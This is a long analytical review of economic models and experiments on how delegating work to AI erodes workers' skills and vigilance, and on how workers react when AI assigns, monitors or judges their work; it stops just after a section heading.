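An employer may let workers' skill decline because maintaining it reduces output now and helps only later, when the AI fails. If an AI does a task better than a worker, giving the task to the AI improves today's results, but the worker loses practice and becomes less able to take over. Economists have built several models of this choice, and in some of them an employer who foresees the decline still accepts it. The models make the trade-off precise, but they rest on assumptions about how people learn and forget, not on measurements.

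### Skill as a reserve

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model an employer who decides, over two periods, how much work to route through its workers. The model has four main quantities:

- the AI's capability, which is the share of tasks it gets right while it is working;
- its failure probability, p, which is how often the employer cannot leave a task to it, for instance because it is offline or the case is outside its range;
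- the worker's skill, which is the share of tasks they would get right alone;
- the engagement share, h, or how much of the work goes through the worker, including close review.

The model focuses on workers who are less skilled than the AI. While the AI is working, involving such a worker lowers the results from the AI's level towards the worker's own. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone, so output depends entirely on their skill.

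Suppose an AI gets 90 of every 100 tasks right when it is working, and a worker alone gets 60 right. Fully involving the worker while the AI is working gives 75, halfway between the two. The AI fails 10% of the time, and the worker then works alone. An employer who leaves everything possible to the AI gets 87 tasks right on average (90% of 90, plus 10% of 60), while one who fully involves the worker gets 73.5 (90% of 75, plus 10% of 60).

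The worker's skill also changes from one period to the next. Workers lose skill when the AI does the work for them, and gain it when they take part. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they need good output to learn from and failures to practise on. After the factors common to both sides cancel out, the gain in skill is proportional to f × p × h and the loss to g × (1 − h), where f is the learning rate and g the erosion rate. Skill stays constant when the two are equal:

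fph = g(1 − h), which gives h = g / (fp + g).

As AI failures become rarer, p falls and the share of work that the employer must route through the worker rises, which is Bainbridge's irony expressed mathematically. If the learning and erosion rates are equal, that share is 1 / (1 + p), which is 77% when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time.

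These high figures depend on the assumption that workers build skill only through failures. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) also calculates the required share when workers learn from checking correct outputs. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as handling a failure, and the failure rate is 10%, the average case teaches 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55 times as much as a failure. The required share then falls to 1 / 1.55, or about 65%.

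| How often the AI fails | Share needed if workers learn only from failures | Share needed if checking a correct output teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 61% |
| 10% | 91% | 65% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% |

With this change, the AI's reliability hardly matters. If workers learned exactly as much from checking a correct output as from handling a failure, the share would be 50% at every failure rate.

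These percentages are illustrative. They assume that people learn as fast as they forget, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If people learned twice as fast as they forgot, the share at a 10% failure rate would be 83% instead of 91%. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, gives shares for real occupations, including 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, but chose the underlying rates to be plausible in direction and rough size rather than estimating them. The radiology share depends more on how much people learn from checking correct work than on how fast they forget. It falls to 67% if they learn half as much from each check, but stays between 85% and 94% if the rate of forgetting is raised or lowered by half.

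Bauer suspects that workers learn little from using AI and cites the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but that experiment did not measure learning. The customer-support agents who followed their AI's suggestions most closely seem to have learned from them, which is a reason to expect that workers learn more than Bauer suspects, at least in that job.

Singh and colleagues also count close review of the AI's output as engagement, so radiologists could engage with more than nine scans in ten while the AI is involved in every scan. Bauer instead takes the radiology figure to mean that radiologists must read that many scans "without decisive machine input".

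### When keeping the skill does not pay

In the earlier example, full involvement reduced the employer's output by 13.5 correct tasks per 100. Suppose the learning and erosion rates are both 0.3. By the next period, a worker whom the employer leaves out falls from 60 correct tasks in 100 to about 52, while a fully involved worker rises to about 61. Because that difference matters only in the 10% of cases where the AI fails, it adds only about 0.9 correct tasks per 100. An employer who looks one period ahead would therefore give up 13.5 tasks to gain fewer than one, and would also have to pay the more skilled worker a higher wage.

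Investing in the worker's skill looks better if involving the worker barely lowers output, if the AI fails often, or over a longer horizon, which the two-period model leaves out. But with a single employer, more reliable AI weakens the case for investment, because the worker must be more involved to maintain the same skill and the employer has less use for it. Singh and colleagues prove that an employer who expects the AI to become more reliable invests the same or less in skill today. The AI's future capability doesn't affect this investment, because in this version of the model a worker's skill affects future output only when the AI fails.

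Two simplifications limit what this implies for oversight. First, the model assumes that everyone recognises a failure immediately, so it describes a person taking over from the AI, not one who must notice that a plausible output is wrong. In the model, involving a less skilled worker while the AI is working can only lower output, whereas a real reviewer might catch some errors without spoiling good work. Second, the model assumes that a failure loses only the output of one task. If a failure could kill a patient or charge thousands of customers twice, a reserve of skill would be worth far more than in this example.

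### What changes when workers can leave

Which workers an employer trains depends on whether they can leave for another employer. An employer with no competitors wants only a reserve of skill to fall back on, so it trains the workers who cost least to train. In the model, being involved in the work adds the most skill for workers whose skill is furthest below the AI's, and their wages also rise the least as they improve. The employer therefore involves its least-skilled workers most, stops once it has the reserve it wants, and lets the skills of its better workers decline.

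Singh and colleagues then add a second employer that pays the same wage for the same skill. Workers now prefer the job that will make them more skilled, because that raises their future pay, so employers can attract them by involving them in tasks. This works best for workers just below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill raises their future wages the most. Training can therefore shift from the least-skilled workers to the most skilled of those below the AI's level. In an appendix, employers can also offer bonuses, and the main results still hold in numerical examples.

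Competition can also reduce training overall, because workers take their skill with them when they leave. If workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, each employer invests no more than a sole employer would, and often less. In one example with two identical employers, one ends up fully involving its workers and the other does not involve them at all. The one that trains nobody earns 7.732 per worker, about 4% more than the other's 7.465, because it benefits from skill that the other paid for. But this example assumes that the AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, and few employers would leave work to such a system.

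Worker mobility also changes how progress in AI affects training. As AI becomes more capable, employers involve workers whose skill is near the AI's level more, because these workers have more to learn from it and the job becomes more attractive. Greater reliability can either increase or reduce worker involvement.

If the prediction about mobility is right, beginners would get the least practice in occupations where people change jobs easily. This resembles the fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, but the model does not explain that fall because it assumes that employing every worker is profitable. Employers in the model decide only how much to involve people, not whether to hire them.

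### The augmentation trap

Many employers are aware of the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observed deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Caosun and Aral (2026) argue in *The Augmentation Trap* that even a manager who foresees the loss of skill exactly may prefer to let it happen.

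In their model, a manager chooses what share of the work to give to an AI, and the worker's skill gradually settles at a level proportional to the share they still do themselves. If the AI does half the work, the worker ends up with half their potential skill. This assumption is harsher than Singh and colleagues' because it means any regular use of AI eventually reduces the worker's skill. The AI's contribution has two parts, one that is the same for every user and one that grows with the user's skill.

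A foresighted manager accepts a permanent loss of output when two conditions hold:

- The gains from AI arrive immediately while skill declines slowly, and the manager cares more about the near future than the distant future.
- The AI is useful enough to be worth adopting but not useful enough to make up for the lost skill in the long run.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this with an AI that gives every worker the same net benefit, whatever their skill. They assume that a worker who gives up AI regains half of any lost skill in about 2.3 years, and that the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. With these values, the second condition holds when the part of the AI's contribution that does not depend on skill is between 0.75 and 1.25 times what a fully skilled worker produces alone.

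Suppose it is exactly equal to what that worker produces. The manager's best choice is then to give the AI an eighth of the work. Output rises by about 11% at once, then slips as the worker's skill declines. It returns to its starting level after about seven years and eventually settles about 1.6% below it. Adopting the AI is rational because this manager values the early gains more than the small permanent loss. A less patient manager would accept the loss for a wider range of AI systems, while one who cared equally about every future year would not accept it at all.

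Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases in which the worker is worse off over their whole career than if the employer had never adopted AI. This requires a conflict of interest between manager and worker. The manager may have a shorter time horizon, or the worker may value their skill for reasons the employer ignores, such as side projects or the ability to change jobs. The conflict must also be large enough to outweigh the worker's early gains. In this model, a worker who chooses how much AI to use never falls into the trap, because they could choose not to use it.

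A manager who expects to leave soon can give AI more of the work than the worker would like. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years gives the AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential if the manager decides and 86% if the worker does. The example doesn't show that this worker is in the trap, which would require comparing their whole career with and without AI.

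When the AI mostly replaces skill, small differences between workers can grow. Less skilled workers gain the most from it, so they use it most and lose skill fastest, which makes them rely on it still more. For some parameter values in the model, workers who start below a certain skill level lose all their skill, while those above it reach their full potential. A manager who plans over a shorter horizon raises that level, so some workers who would have become experts lose their skill instead.

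In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) find a similar split in a model with no conflict of interest. People in the model delegate more whenever the AI's results look better than their own, without considering the effect on their skill. Delegating weakens that skill, which makes the AI look better still. Depending on where they start, people end up either skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant on AI. A more capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to full reliance. The split disappears if people delegate a fixed share of the work regardless of recent results, although they still lose some skill. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not fitted it to data.

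An employer might not notice the loss of skill in time to reconsider. In the Caosun and Aral model, output rises at first whenever adopting AI is worthwhile, so early productivity figures look equally good whether or not output will later fall. To tell these cases apart, the employer would have to test how well people work without AI.

Caosun and Aral's most questionable assumption is that using AI always reduces people's practice and never teaches them anything. They acknowledge that their results do not apply where AI builds skill, and that workers who lose one skill may gain another. For example, an engineer who writes less code may become better at designing systems, but their model would include only the loss of coding skill.

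### The price of vigilance

Even if workers keep their skills, their employer has to give them a reason to use those skills. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the "human-AI contracting paradox," in which paying someone to look for an AI's errors costs more as those errors become rarer.

Suppose checking an output takes effort worth $1 to the worker, and a check always catches any error. The employer cannot see whether the worker has checked, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100, and at 0.1% it must be at least $1,000. The employer pays almost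 all of this money for outputs that would have been correct without a check.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. Under more elaborate pay rules that still depend only on accuracy, the cost also grows without limit as errors disappear. It might grow much more slowly, though, because the minimum proved for these rules rises only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate.

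The result depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't replace large bonuses with large fines for missed errors. The second is that workers care only about money and effort. A doctor who would be horrified to miss a tumour would need a smaller bonus, although according to Wharton's article, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

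Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in the AI's outputs. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the employer pays $20 for each one a worker corrects, the worker earns an average of $1 for each output checked, however rare the AI's own errors are. The expected cost stays at $1 per output instead of rising to $100 or $1,000. The employer must know the correct answers, and workers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's own, or workers would learn to look for the wrong things.

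Solving the pay problem does not make checking worthwhile, however. If an undetected error costs the employer $50, a check that catches every error is worth $5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only 50 cents when it is wrong 1% of the time. If the check costs $1, the employer would stop paying for it once the error rate fell below 2%. That decision is sensible if the employer bears the whole loss from an error, but not if much of the harm falls on patients, customers or the public.

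According to Wharton, an employer facing these costs may delay adopting a better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article also suggests a less drastic option, which is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Reviewers could then concentrate on the tasks where errors are likely. (Wharton used generative AI to help write the article, which its staff then edited.)

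James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor model both the cost of keeping workers vigilant and the loss of skill. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast about the model, Shumsky says that AI is most troublesome when it is right often enough that people are tempted to stop checking it, but still wrong often enough to matter. In this range, a better AI can reduce profits because the employer has to spend more on incentives to keep workers checking. Making a skill easier to relearn can also backfire, since workers who expect to catch up later have less reason to stay vigilant now.

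This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who find that a moderately reliable AI can be the best one for building skill. The results differ because Singh and colleagues assume that the AI's failures are obvious and the worker has to take over, which provides practice. In the Tuck model, a worker can pass on a wrong output without looking at it and learn nothing from the failure. A system that reports when it cannot handle a case may therefore preserve skill better than one that gives a confident wrong answer, even if both fail equally often.

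### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from a single employer to the whole economy. They expect cheaper computing to keep lowering the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of checking its work continues to depend on human time and experience. As the gap widens, people's capacity to check AI's output increasingly limits how much useful work AI can do. They point out that AI first spread in uses where people could check the result within seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

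In their account, the greatest danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that uses AI for such tasks without checking the results keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the harm if the AI makes a mistake. Skipping the checks can therefore be profitable for each company and still be bad for society. The models of vigilance pay mostly leave out this harm to others because they concern the conflict between an employer and its own workers.

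Like Brookings, Catalini and colleagues expect automating junior work to shrink the supply of experts. They add that existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. A company has little reason to prevent the loss of experts if it can hire those whom others have trained. Singh and colleagues describe the same free-rider problem.

Verification may become less scarce if checking gets cheaper. Automated tests already check some properties of code at little cost, and AI can review the work of other AI systems. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the systems they check, which would create false confidence. This concern is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how often the reviewer and the original system make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also expect better monitoring tools and training to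 increase people's capacity to verify, so even in their account the shortage could ease.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The best-tested prediction is that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters spent more time when they had the weaker AI partly supports it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They did not simply defer to the AI, because they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

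Neither experiment tested the claim about pay. A test would vary both the AI's error rate and the bonus for accuracy, to see whether the bonus needed to keep people checking rises as steeply as the theory predicts. Yin and colleagues assume that workers know the AI's error rate, but workers may instead react to what they believe about the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's capability, and finds that this affects their effort and whether a better AI improves the combined result. If workers overestimate how often an AI fails, keeping them vigilant could cost less than the standard theory implies.

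The predictions about skill have less support. Singh and colleagues, like Caosun and Aral, motivate their models with earlier studies of skill loss. Those studies inspired the models' assumptions, so they cannot also serve as tests of the predictions.

Caosun and Aral predict that people who rely heavily on AI will do worse without it, and suggest using outages to test this. However, customer-support agents who had used AI kept gains in speed during outages. This is hard to reconcile with the model, because Caosun and Aral list scripted customer service as an example of work in which AI would erode skill completely. The agents may still have lost other skills, but their speed suggests that the model's assumption that AI use never teaches anything is wrong for at least some jobs.

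Researchers have yet to test the other main predictions about skill. Singh and colleagues' central prediction is that job mobility can shift training from the least-skilled workers to the most skilled of those below the AI's level. They call it "testable", but a test would require records of who does which tasks with AI and who changes jobs. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly assigning some managers to short-term bonuses and others to rewards for results over several years. If they are right, managers with short-term bonuses should use more AI and their workers should lose more skill, but only where the AI's benefits are too small to make up for the loss.

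Researchers also need to measure the engagement share. Singh and colleagues propose periodically giving workers tasks without AI and estimating learning and erosion rates from the changes in their results. To find out how much people learn from checking correct work, researchers could randomly assign some workers to check outputs that are nearly always right and others to handle mostly failures, and compare how well both groups work without AI.

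## Are workers satisfied when an AI assigns their tasks?

Workers can be satisfied with tasks that an AI assigns, at least when the tasks suit them. In the experiment that measured this most directly, people were more satisfied when an AI gave them images that people tend to recognise, whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen the images. That experiment took only about ten minutes. Field experiments with warehouse workers, legal analysts and couriers lasted longer, but they mostly measured productivity, perceived fairness or a sense of autonomy rather than satisfaction.

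An AI might also take over other parts of a manager's job. People seem to react worse when it monitors them or judges their work than when it assigns their tasks.

### An AI that passes on the images people recognise

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) studied what they call "AI delegation", in which an AI system shares a task with a person and decides who does which part.

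The task was to say which of 16 kinds of object, such as an airplane, a bear or a boat, appeared in a distorted photograph. For each image, the system estimates how likely its own answer is to be right and how likely a person is to get the image right. It passes the image to a person if the second estimate is higher. For example, if it estimates a 55% chance that its own answer is right and an 80% chance that a person's would be, the person gets the image. If the estimate for its own answer were 90%, it would keep the image, even though the person would probably have been right too.

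The system learned to make the second estimate from crowd workers' answers in an earlier study, so it predicts what people in general find easy and uses no information about the person it is working with.

Hemmer and colleagues recruited 196 participants online and randomly divided them into three groups. Each participant labelled 20 images. Two groups received images that the AI had selected for people, but only one of these groups knew about the AI. The third group worked alone on images drawn at random from the whole test set.

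| Group | Images labelled correctly | Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-selected images, told about the AI | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| AI-selected images, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images, working alone | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Both groups with AI-selected images were about 0.3 points more satisfied than the people working alone, a moderate difference. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the images raised satisfaction and that knowing about the AI had no further effect. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment could have missed it if knowing about the AI raised or lowered satisfaction by up to roughly a quarter of a point.

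Self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability, statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain in satisfaction. After adjustment for differences between participants, those who knew about the AI were 0.34 points more satisfied than those working alone, and their higher self-efficacy accounted for 0.29 points of this. They also labelled 3.4 more images correctly out of 20, but higher self-efficacy accounted for only about 0.5 of those 3.4 images. Most of the rest probably came from having easier images.

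The analysis can't show that confidence caused the satisfaction, because the researchers measured both after the task, in the same questionnaire. People who found the images easy may have felt both capable and pleased as a result. The two measures also overlap. The three satisfaction questions asked people how satisfied they were with their own performance, how satisfied they were with how much they had learned, and how much they had enjoyed the task. The published score combines all three, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from enjoyment.

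### How little of the work people got

The paper does not state what share of the images the AI passed on to people, but it can be calculated from the published accuracies. Alone, the AI labelled 75.8% of the test images correctly, but only 60% of those it selected for people. Together, the AI and the people who knew about it would have labelled 80.0% of the whole test set correctly.

The combined result can differ from the AI's own only on the images the AI passed to people. People were right on 84.5% of those images, compared with 60% for the AI, a gain of 24.5 percentage points. The gain across all the images was 4.2 points, so the AI must have passed on about 17% of them (4.2 / 24.5), or roughly 41 of the 240 test images.

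By the same arithmetic, the AI was right on about 79% of the images it kept, and people would have been right on about 64%. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but the AI still mislabelled about 42 of the images it kept. Nobody checked those images, so the participants contributed to the result without overseeing the AI.

They also had little sense of how much the AI would do in practice. If it passed on 17% of images, it would label nearly 100 for every 20 it passed on. The participants who knew about the AI saw only five images that it had labelled, so they may have thought that it left most of the work to them. Losing five-sixths of a job to AI could affect satisfaction quite differently, but the experiment did not test this.

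The study also did not measure skill over time. Someone who worked with this system for months would practise on the images it passed to them and rarely see the others. If the system then failed, they would have to label those other images without having practised on them, and people were worse at those images to begin with.

The participants earned $1.50 for a task that needed no training and had little reason to care who chose their images. Hemmer and colleagues expect that people who find meaning in their work may resent an AI that takes away the parts of it they want to do, and that experts may want more control over the AI's decisions or more explanation of them. The researchers did not compare the AI with a human manager, the usual alternative in a workplace.

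### Identical lists from a person and a machine

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, made a comparison of this kind in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers there collect items from the shelves using a "pick list", typically of about 20 items. Before the experiment, they took printed lists from a pile on a table. During the 15-day experiment, half of the workers received their lists from a person who seemed to have a say in who got which list. The other half scanned a bar code and received a list that an algorithm had apparently chosen for them.

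Bai and colleagues used the same rule to assign lists in both groups. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, an algorithm set every assignment, and the researchers made sure that the lists were equally difficult. The experiment therefore tested how workers respond to the apparent source of an assignment, and cannot show whether an algorithm assigns work better than a manager.

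Workers whose lists appeared to come from an algorithm rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked items 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The 17.9% figure is the simple average, and the 15.6% figure adjusts for differences in workers, time of day and workload. The gain lasted beyond the first day, when the algorithm's novelty might have explained it.

One explanation is that workers suspect a human distributor of giving them too many items or playing favourites, as Olin Blog, a publication of Washington University's business school, suggests. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai also attributes the efficiency gain to perceived fairness. The gains were largest among workers who said they were more sensitive to fairness at work, which supports this explanation.

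The experiment covered only 50 workers, but a second one with different warehouse workers produced similar results. The preference doesn't seem limited to Chinese warehouses, since Americans in online experiments also considered algorithmic assignment fairer when they imagined doing the job.

The workers rated the fairness of the process, and someone can think a process is fair while disliking the job or its pace. UCLA Anderson Review therefore goes further than the evidence when it says the productivity gains seem to come from "happier workers". The warehouse paid by the hour, so picking faster did not directly earn the workers more. Both ways of handing out lists were new to them, so it is unclear whether getting lists from a machine motivated one group or getting them from a person discouraged the other.

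The result also shows that perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether an assignment rule is fair, because the workers judged the same rule differently depending on who seemed to be applying it. If an employer introduced an algorithm that favoured some workers, the others might be slow to suspect favouritism.

### Managers who know their staff

Unlike the human distributor in the warehouse, managers in Peru's environmental enforcement agency had the chance to use what they knew about their workers when assigning tasks. The agency's analysts seem to have finished less work on time when an algorithm replaced the managers in this role.

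Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied the legal analysts who prepare the agency's cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. In the second half of 2023, managers assigned cases to 39 randomly chosen analysts, and an algorithm assigned cases to another 56. The algorithm was an optimisation program with parameters set by the agency, not an AI system that had learned from data. It was designed to maximise the number of cases finished, given each case's complexity and expiry date and each analyst's capacity, and to even out workloads.

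Analysts finished 44.1% of cases on time when managers had assigned them and 37.8% when the algorithm had. (The paper gives 40.4% for managers, but its tables show that this is the average for both groups.) After adjustment for differences among cases and among analysts, the gap was 5 percentage points, or about 42 of the 833 cases that the algorithm assigned. The evidence for this gap is borderline, since chance alone would produce one at least this large about 7% of the time if the method of assignment made no difference.

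Ferreira and Cermeño León think that managers did better because they knew who could handle difficult cases. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to less experienced analysts. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was only 3 points. Most of the shortfall in finished cases came from complex cases, although this result is borderline too. The researchers found no sign that either method led to better legal work, as measured by fines and appeals.

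The comparison was somewhat unfair to the algorithm. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts on its lists, so the algorithm could not have matched cases to their strengths. The managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, so they may have assigned cases more carefully. An algorithm with better information might have closed the gap.

The algorithm may have been more useful for giving advice. It also suggested dates for finishing each stage of a case, and the agency showed analysts these dates for only some cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if they saw its dates. The effect seemed stronger when a manager had assigned the case, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

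Nobody asked the analysts how satisfied they were. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that more equal workloads may have made the algorithm seem fairer and the analysts more satisfied. If so, satisfaction rose while productivity fell. They checked whether the algorithm did relatively better in teams with more unequal workloads, where analysts would have had the most to gain from equal treatment, and found no sign that it did.

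### Couriers who choose from a list

The pickers and analysts had to do the work they received, whoever assigned it. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an algorithm leaves workers some choice. They worked with one of Asia's largest delivery riders' unions and recruited members who used the leading food-delivery app in their market.

The researchers randomly assigned the riders to one of three groups. In the first, an algorithm determined which orders a rider delivered. In the second, the AI recommended a list of orders and the rider chose one. In the third, riders worked without the AI.

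According to Kyung's summary of the study, riders who chose from the AI's list took longer over their deliveries but earned more profit than those who had no choice. They also reported a stronger sense of autonomy and competence than either of the other groups.

Unsurprisingly, riders felt more autonomous when they could choose than when the algorithm decided for them. More interestingly, they also felt more autonomous than riders who worked without the AI. A list of suitable orders may make a choice feel more meaningful, perhaps because riders can compare the options easily. The higher profit may also have helped riders feel proficient, much as easier images probably raised self-efficacy in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues.

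Kyung's summary does not give the size of any of these differences. Autonomy and proficiency probably contribute to satisfaction, but may not, and union members may care more about control over their work than other couriers do. Customers also presumably waited longer for their food, so a delivery company might prefer to dictate orders even if couriers would rather choose.

### When AI watches the work

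Besides assigning tasks, an AI can monitor workers as they do them. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults about AI monitoring. They read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose employer was introducing continuous safety monitoring. In one version, trained human supervisors watched for hazards, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. In the others, an AI did this alone or together with human supervisors.

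Respondents expected the worker to be slightly less satisfied with the job under AI monitoring than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. They also expected the worker to find the job a little less meaningful. The effects on perceived dignity and privacy were much larger, at about 0.4 standard deviations each. Respondents thought the AI would be about as effective as human supervisors at improving safety.

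Keeping human supervisors alongside the AI hardly helped. Expected job satisfaction was still 0.12 standard deviations lower than with human supervisors alone, and the effects on dignity and privacy were nearly the same as with AI alone. Nikolova had expected workers to react less negatively to the combination because they would still have a person to deal with. Adding human supervisors to make AI monitoring safer may therefore not make it more acceptable to workers.

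However, the respondents were judging how an imaginary worker would feel. Only about half of them were employed, and their average age was about 55. People who worked under such a system might get used to it, or come to dislike it more than outsiders expect. Nikolova also asked about satisfaction with the whole job, whereas Hemmer and colleagues asked about a single task, so the results are not directly comparable.

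### When AI judges the work

People may also put in less effort when they expect an AI to judge the result. In an experiment in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 American volunteers wrote messages asking for donations to a food bank. Some expected a group of people to rate their messages, and others expected an AI to.

Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those who expected an AI rating spent 36 to 40 seconds (12% to 14%) less on a message that typically took about five minutes. Those who cared more spent about as long either way. Paying volunteers for higher ratings made them work longer in general, but those who cared less still spent less time when they expected an AI rating.

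The volunteers thought that an AI would be less fair than human raters and, above all, worse at recognising a good message. People have a sensible reason to try less hard if they doubt that the judge can recognise better work. This doubt accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort in the less committed group, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

It did not help to tell volunteers that the AI would judge how sympathetic, moving and relatable a message was. They accepted that it would look for these qualities, but still doubted that it could judge them well. A week later, the researchers told the volunteers how their messages had done. Volunteers whose messages were rated by AI still considered the process less fair and less effective, even if they had received a good rating.

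Abel and colleagues measured effort but did not ask about satisfaction. Writing time is only loosely related to the quality of a message, so the charity may have lost less than the fall in effort suggests. The finding still matters for employers who rely on effort they can't specify in a contract, such as the careful attention that oversight requires.

### Lower pay without complaint

AI evaluation does not always reduce motivation. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people worked in a simulated workplace inside the video game Minecraft. Each had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

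| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Perceived fairness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 29 cents | Baseline | Baseline |
| Person with an AI's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI using rules based on human principles | 18 cents | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

The rule-based AI cut pay by about 40%, yet workers did not consider it less fair than a human manager. When workers received a lower rating than they had given themselves, those with a human manager felt unfairly treated, while those with the rule-based AI reacted much less strongly. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as impersonal and so are less likely to take a bad rating from it as disrespect.

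The finding on motivation is less certain than the paper's title implies. Dong and colleagues did not detect a loss of motivation from the rule-based AI, but there may still have been one. The rule-based AI's estimated effect was about half as large as the other AI's, and the margin of error includes an effect just as large. The two AIs also differed in both how they judged people and how harshly, so the experiment can't show which difference workers objected to.

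The workers were mostly young men who already played Minecraft, and they spent only about 40 minutes on the task. They could not talk to one another. In a real workplace, they would probably compare their pay and might then object to the cuts. Dong and colleagues warn that an AI that seems impartial could allow "silent exploitation", in which workers accept worse treatment because it does not provoke them. An employer should therefore not take a lack of complaints as evidence that an AI manager treats people well.

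### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things, but four features of the arrangements probably matter as well.

The best-supported explanation for the difference between Hemmer and colleagues' result and the one from Peru is how well the tasks fit the worker. The image system estimated what people would be good at, while the algorithm in Peru took little account of who was experienced enough for a difficult case. But dividing work efficiently does not always give people tasks they find easy. The image system passes on anything a person is more likely than the AI to get right, even if both will probably get it wrong. Hemmer and colleagues mention cancer screening as a possible use, with the AI handling simple cases and doctors the complex ones. Under such a rule, doctors might be wrong more often than before and feel less capable, which could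 lower their satisfaction.

Whether people see an AI as fair seems to depend on what it decides. The warehouse workers may have trusted a machine more because sharing out lists of items requires little judgement and a person could show favouritism. The volunteers trusted a machine less to rate emotional writing, which they thought required human judgement. These views are consistent, so the same person could welcome an AI that assigns tasks but object to one that judges the results.

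Having a choice is a plausible reason why couriers who picked from the AI's list felt more autonomous and proficient than those whose deliveries the AI chose for them. It explains the other results less well, because participants in the image experiment had no choice and were still more satisfied. They may not have missed it in a ten-minute task, whereas each order affects how far a courier travels and how much they earn.

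What the AI replaces also matters. In the image experiment it did not replace a manager, in the warehouse it seemed to replace someone workers might suspect of favouritism, and in Peru it replaced managers who had useful knowledge of their staff. Nikolova's respondents disliked AI supervision almost as much when the human supervisors stayed, so they seem to object to constant observation by a machine rather than to the loss of human contact, which Nikolova had thought might bother them.

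These explanations are tentative because they come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. An employer could test each one by randomly varying whether an AI or a manager assigns tasks, whether the assignments take account of each worker's strengths, and whether workers can refuse them. The employer would need to keep asking workers about their satisfaction for months. It would also need to test how well they perform unaided, since people could be content with tasks that let their other skills decline.

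## How does giving tasks to AI change satisfaction with the work that remains?

People often enjoy doing a task with AI, but in one set of experiments they found the next task duller when they had to do it alone. The experiments were short, and surveys of whole workforces have so far found little connection between AI and job satisfaction. How delegating to AI affects satisfaction probably depends on which tasks people give up, and on whether they keep a substantive role or mostly approve what the AI produces.

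### Boredom on the next task

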